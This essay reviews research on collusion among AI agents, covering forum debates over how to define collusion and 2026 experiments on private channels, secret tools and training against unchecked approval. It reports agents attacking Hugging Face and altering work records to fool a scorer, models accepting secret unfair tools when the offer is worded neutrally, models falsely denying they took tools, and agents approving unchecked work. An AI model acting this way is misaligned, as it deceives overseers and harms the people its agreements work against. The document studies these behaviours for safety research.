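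Selective cooperation is hardest to learn when training contains only approved work. If a developer trains a model on 10,000 legitimate team tasks, a model that always helps its teammates will behave identically to one that helps only when its principal would approve, so training doesn't favour the narrower rule. But the developer could add tasks where the two rules conflict, such as one where a teammate proposes deleting a difficult test, and reward the model for declining. Accountants learn a similar distinction, and most of them cooperate on audits without helping each other embezzle. Approved and unapproved cooperation have a similar structure, which makes the distinction hard to learn by accident, but a developer may still be able to teach it. It is less clear whether the model would apply the distinction in situations the developer never thought to include.

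### Whether secrecy marks the difference

One reply on the forum was that the two cases differ because collusion is a secret agreement. Agents working on a coding project will readily tell an outsider what they are doing, and a monitor can report an attacker openly, but a monitor that protects an attacker has to hide something from the human.

The definition doesn't always match what people want, however.

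| | **People want it** | **People do not want it** |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | Agents divide up a coding project | Agents attack Hugging Face, making little effort to hide it from people |
| **Secret** | Friends plan a surprise party | Assistants agree to hide a mistake from their users |

Few people would say that friends planning a surprise party were colluding, unless the guest of honour hated parties, but many have said that the agents that attacked Hugging Face colluded. One reader argued that those agents were secretive because they had tried to alter the records of their work, and so must have wanted to hide a message board that repeated what was in those records. But the investigators concluded that the agents had tried to alter the records to fool the automated scorer.

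A rule against secret agreements could still be useful because, as long as people have more power than AI systems, the most dangerous plans against people will usually have to be secret. The person who proposed the definition thought that developers could probably train models to follow such a rule with existing methods if they accepted some drawbacks. For example, a model might refuse to test a computer system's security because it thinks that doing so would be colluding with its user against the system's owner.

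Developers would also have to decide what agents must disclose. If agents report everything, people will have too much to read. If they report only what is on a list, they may leave out a danger that nobody foresaw, and if they report anything surprising, they have to judge what would surprise people. One reader thought this made the rule about as hard to train as full alignment. Another replied that a ban on virus research also has unclear limits, and that developers have still found it much easier to enforce than full alignment is to achieve. The comparison may be too optimistic, because a request about viruses usually reveals its subject, while an agent can't tell whether an agreement is secret unless it knows what other people know. Disclosure helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI let its test continue after staff had found the agents' earlier message board.

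Another proposal was to define collusion as cooperation that society disapproves of. Two friends who improve a business plan together may hurt their competitors, but people don't call this collusion because society allows competition. This definition is closer to how people use the word, but a model can follow it only if it has already learned what people approve of, which is much of what alignment is supposed to achieve.

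Researchers can define collusion by payoffs alone, without considering approval. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* adopts a definition that Foxabbott and colleagues proposed in 2023, under which a group colludes if all its members do better, and its victims do worse, than under some baseline. A computer can apply this test, but someone still has to decide which victims matter, because the test would also count the monitor and the human as colluding if they both gained by shutting down the attacker.

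### Ability and inclination

An agent's inclination to collude doesn't always match its ability to do so. According to the forum argument, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so because they were so strongly inclined to work together, and very simple safeguards could have stopped them. More skilled agents might be able to get past the same safeguards but not want to. Its author therefore proposes building models that are extremely good at coordinating and using them to find out which safeguards work in the worst case. Other researchers could study the conditions under which agents form groups that nobody wants.

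One reader thought cooperation was mainly an ability, and expected any superintelligence, friendly or not, to be able to cooperate with copies of itself. If so, withholding that ability would only delay the problem, and developers would eventually have to rely on shaping what agents are inclined to do.

### What agents do with a private channel

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when two agents on a team can talk privately. In one environment, each agent represents a software engineer and claims one task. The team scores more if its agents complete more tasks, choose important ones and match them to their skills, and it loses points if two agents claim the same task. Other environments involve scheduling meetings and moving patients through hospitals.

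Because the shared objective is an explicit formula, the researchers can calculate how far the team falls short of its best possible score. They can also calculate each agent's regret, which is the best reward it could have had, given what the others chose, minus the reward it got. If the two agents with the private channel have an average regret of 1 and the others have an average of 3, the pair's "coalition advantage" is 3 − 1 = 2. This measures how well the pair did relative to its teammates, and the pair can do better than them without hurting the team's total score.

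The researchers also had GPT-5.4 rate the agents' messages from 0, for no evidence of collusion, to 5. They compared a team that had only a public channel with one in which two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel. Nobody suggested that the pair collude. In a third version, the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward. The table shows how many of the 19 models changed compared with the public-only team.

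| | Private channel alone | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 (57.89%) | 15 (78.95%) |
| Judge's score rose by at least 1 point | 2 (10.53%) | 15 (78.95%) |

The 57.89% figure is weak evidence that the private channel increases a model's advantage. If the channel made no difference and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 of the 19 would rise about 32% of the time, and at least 15 about 1% of the time. The average advantage across all models rose by 0.31 points with the private channel alone, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero. Nakamura and colleagues then tested GPT-4.1-mini more thoroughly and found a statistically significant rise of 2.18 points. They treat this result as exploratory because they picked the model for the large rise it had already shown.

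The judge's score adds evidence about plans that the agents do not carry out, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". With the private channel alone, the score rose by an average of 0.51 points (confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The channel reliably changed the agents' messages but did not reliably change their actions. A pair may also gain an advantage without discussing a plan that the judge would notice, so actions can provide evidence that messages do not.

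Some of this talk may have been harmless. In a message the researchers give as an example of unprompted collusion, one agent claims a task that suits it and suggests that its partner take another so they don't duplicate work, which would help the whole team. A private channel also gives agents more opportunity to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate this effect from that of secrecy.

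People also found some of the judge's questions difficult. Three people rated 36 conversations. Their agreement on whether collusion had occurred was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It was only 0.51 on whether agents had tried or planned to persuade, deceive or manipulate others. This supports the forum argument that the two kinds of cooperation look alike, at least to someone who sees only the messages.

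Agents told to collude did not always benefit. Those running on Kimi-K2 gained no significant advantage, even when they chose their tasks first. They did not take the better tasks that were available. In another test, a simple instruction to maximise the pair's reward worked better than one that urged the agents to deceive their teammates. Larger models also tended to gain less than smaller ones from a private channel when they were not told to collude, so more able models do not seem more inclined to collude in this setting.

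### Offers that models refuse only when they sound unfair

The experiments with secret tools isolate the agents' inclination to collude more clearly, because the agents had to choose whether to acquire the means to do it. The experiments used two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card. Only the next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge risks elimination. In Cleanup, players compete for apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a shared river. Players can also freeze one another for a few turns.

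One tool was a private channel to another player. The other gave a pair of players secret hints, such as advice never to challenge each other. A model that accepted either tool chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner accepted too.

The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Even so, 10 of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. The researchers then tried five other wordings. The table shows how often these two models and GPT-4.1 accepted the private channel.

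| Wording of the offer | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-72B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: secret and unfair | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Neutral: private and exclusive, with no mention of unfairness or of working against others | 100% | 58% | 100% |
| Does not say that the game's designer is offering the tool | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Does not call the advantage unfair | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Raises ethical concerns | 0% | 0% | 0% |
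| Raises ethical concerns and warns of penalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the neutral wording, Qwen also accepted the secret hints 90% of the time and Claude 49%. The tools themselves had not changed.

To check whether the models were refusing or accepting everything, the researchers offered them fair tools, which gave help with strategy and were openly available to all players. Qwen always accepted these tools, so it had been distinguishing fair tools from unfair ones. Claude refused them too, which makes its refusal of the unfair tools less informative. Under the neutral wording, the two models accepted harmless tools at most 37% of the time, less often than they accepted the secret ones, so they were not accepting everything that sounded neutral.

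Four models from 2026 also changed their answers with the wording.

| Model | Private channel: unfair wording | Private channel: neutral wording | Secret hints: unfair wording | Secret hints: neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Someone who wants an agent to collude has no reason to call the plan unfair. The agents on OpenAI's message board asked one another for help with a problem they all had. A developer who tested a model only with openly unfair offers could conclude that it refuses all collusion, when it refuses only offers that sound like collusion.

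The results also show that a model's inclination can change while its ability stays the same. When the offer of a private channel was worded neutrally, Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate rose from 0% to 100%, but it was no better at using the channel. Models can therefore have the skill and decline to use it. The difficulty is getting them to decline because of the effect on other players, as they should, rather than because the offer contains the word "unfair".

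Some acceptances may be less troubling than they appear, because Liar's Bar is a game about deception and a model could reasonably think that a tool from the game's designer is part of the rules. GPT-4.1 accepted the private channel only about half as often when the offer did not mention the designer. Removing the instructions to maximise survival and points reduced its acceptance of the secret hints from 100% to 14%, but it still always accepted the private channel.

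In games between four small models, agents that had the tools used them against the other players. In Liar's Bar, partners with a private channel challenged 31% of claims, compared with 98% when the same players had no channel, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. In 74% of their messages, they promised not to challenge each other. Among the 12 models, however, a single refusal could prevent an alliance. GPT-4.1 nearly always chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner for the secret hints, and Claude refused every time, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to a working alliance.

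The researchers later asked the four newer models whether they had accepted a tool. Three sometimes falsely said no, almost always when the questioner could not check the record. In 65 of the 72 false denials about secret tools, the model also kept the tool. A rule that relies on agents to disclose their own agreements would therefore also need independent records.

### Training agents not to approve unchecked work

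In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to train an unwanted kind of cooperation out of a model. In each of ten rounds, two agents each complete a task and then decide whether to approve the other's work. The rule lets them approve it only after reading the full log of the other agent's work. But their messages are too short to carry the log, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject everything.

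After each round, the agents learn whether the work was correct. It is correct 87% of the time, and a correct verdict earns 10 points. An agent that approves without checking therefore earns an average of 8.7 points for its verdict, while an agent that follows the rule earns 1.3. The untrained agents began by following the rule but soon persuaded themselves to stop. Over the ten rounds, both approved without the log 65% of the time.

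Punishing agents for approving faulty work would make rejection worthwhile only if the penalty were large. If a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the extra penalty for approving faulty work would have to be more than about 11 points, or more than 36 if the work were correct 95% of the time. Agents therefore have a stronger incentive not to check each other's work as they get better at their tasks.

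Luo and colleagues instead rewarded the model according to whether it had the evidence. With the log, it gained a point for a correct verdict and lost one for a wrong verdict. Without the log, it lost a point for approving and got nothing for rejecting. After training, both agents approved without the log in only 1% of rounds, and their success at their own tasks hardly changed. They had not simply learned to reject everything, since when the researchers allowed longer messages, the trained agents approved 92.3% of the work whose full log they had received, compared with 92.0% before training.

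In this game, training removed an unwanted kind of approval and kept the useful kind. The training also worked when the researchers reworded the rule. But the rule was unusually precise, and a program could compare text to check whether the log had arrived. Developers have no such check for whether a principal would approve of a plan that two agents have just invented.

It is also doubtful that the agents were colluding, although Luo and colleagues call it collusion. An agent gains by approving unchecked work whatever its partner does. Untrained agents did so in 72.5% of their verdicts with an untrained partner and in 69% with a trained partner that usually refused. The agents seem to have responded independently to the same incentive. Training agents to resist such an incentive may be easier than training them to refuse a partner that offers something in return.

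### Training cooperation and measuring what else changes

The most direct test of the forum argument would be to train models to cooperate on approved work, then measure whether they became more likely to cooperate in ways people do not want. A brief search found no such experiment from 2025 or 2026.

Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, did something close to the first half. They used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two teams of five agents, with each team discussing its move and then voting. They trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on another model's arguments for cooperating, keeping only those that appealed to everyone's welfare and discarding those that recommended retaliation.

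Placing one trained agent among four untrained teammates raised the team's rate of cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2%. When the trained agent could announce its vote but not argue for it, the rate was 38%, so most of the gain came from its skill at persuasion rather than its own inclination to cooperate.

The researchers then put trained agents in a simulation where 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive and must trade with their neighbours. The agents had instructions to put their own interests first. They completed trades in 91.5% of their encounters, compared with 21.6% for untrained agents with the same instructions, and 85% of them avoided starvation, compared with 13% of the untrained agents.

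Cooperation learned in one game therefore carried over to a very different one, even though the instructions discouraged it. That was welcome in this case, but a company that told its agents to compete for customers might not want them to divide up the market with a rival's agents. The results don't show whether the trained agents would do this, because their trades helped both sides and the simulation had no customers for them to harm.

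A fuller experiment could train three copies of one model: the first on team tasks, the second on similar tasks done alone, and the third on team tasks mixed with cases where it should refuse a teammate. Researchers would then give each copy opportunities to collude with other agents by hiding mistakes, fixing prices or cheating on tests, in situations unlike its training. If the first copy colluded more often than the second, ordinary teamwork training would be adding to the danger. If the third worked as well in a team as the first but colluded no more than the second, developers would have a way to teach teamwork without making models more inclined to collude. The researchers would also need to order each copy to collude, because a copy that seems unwilling may only be bad at it.
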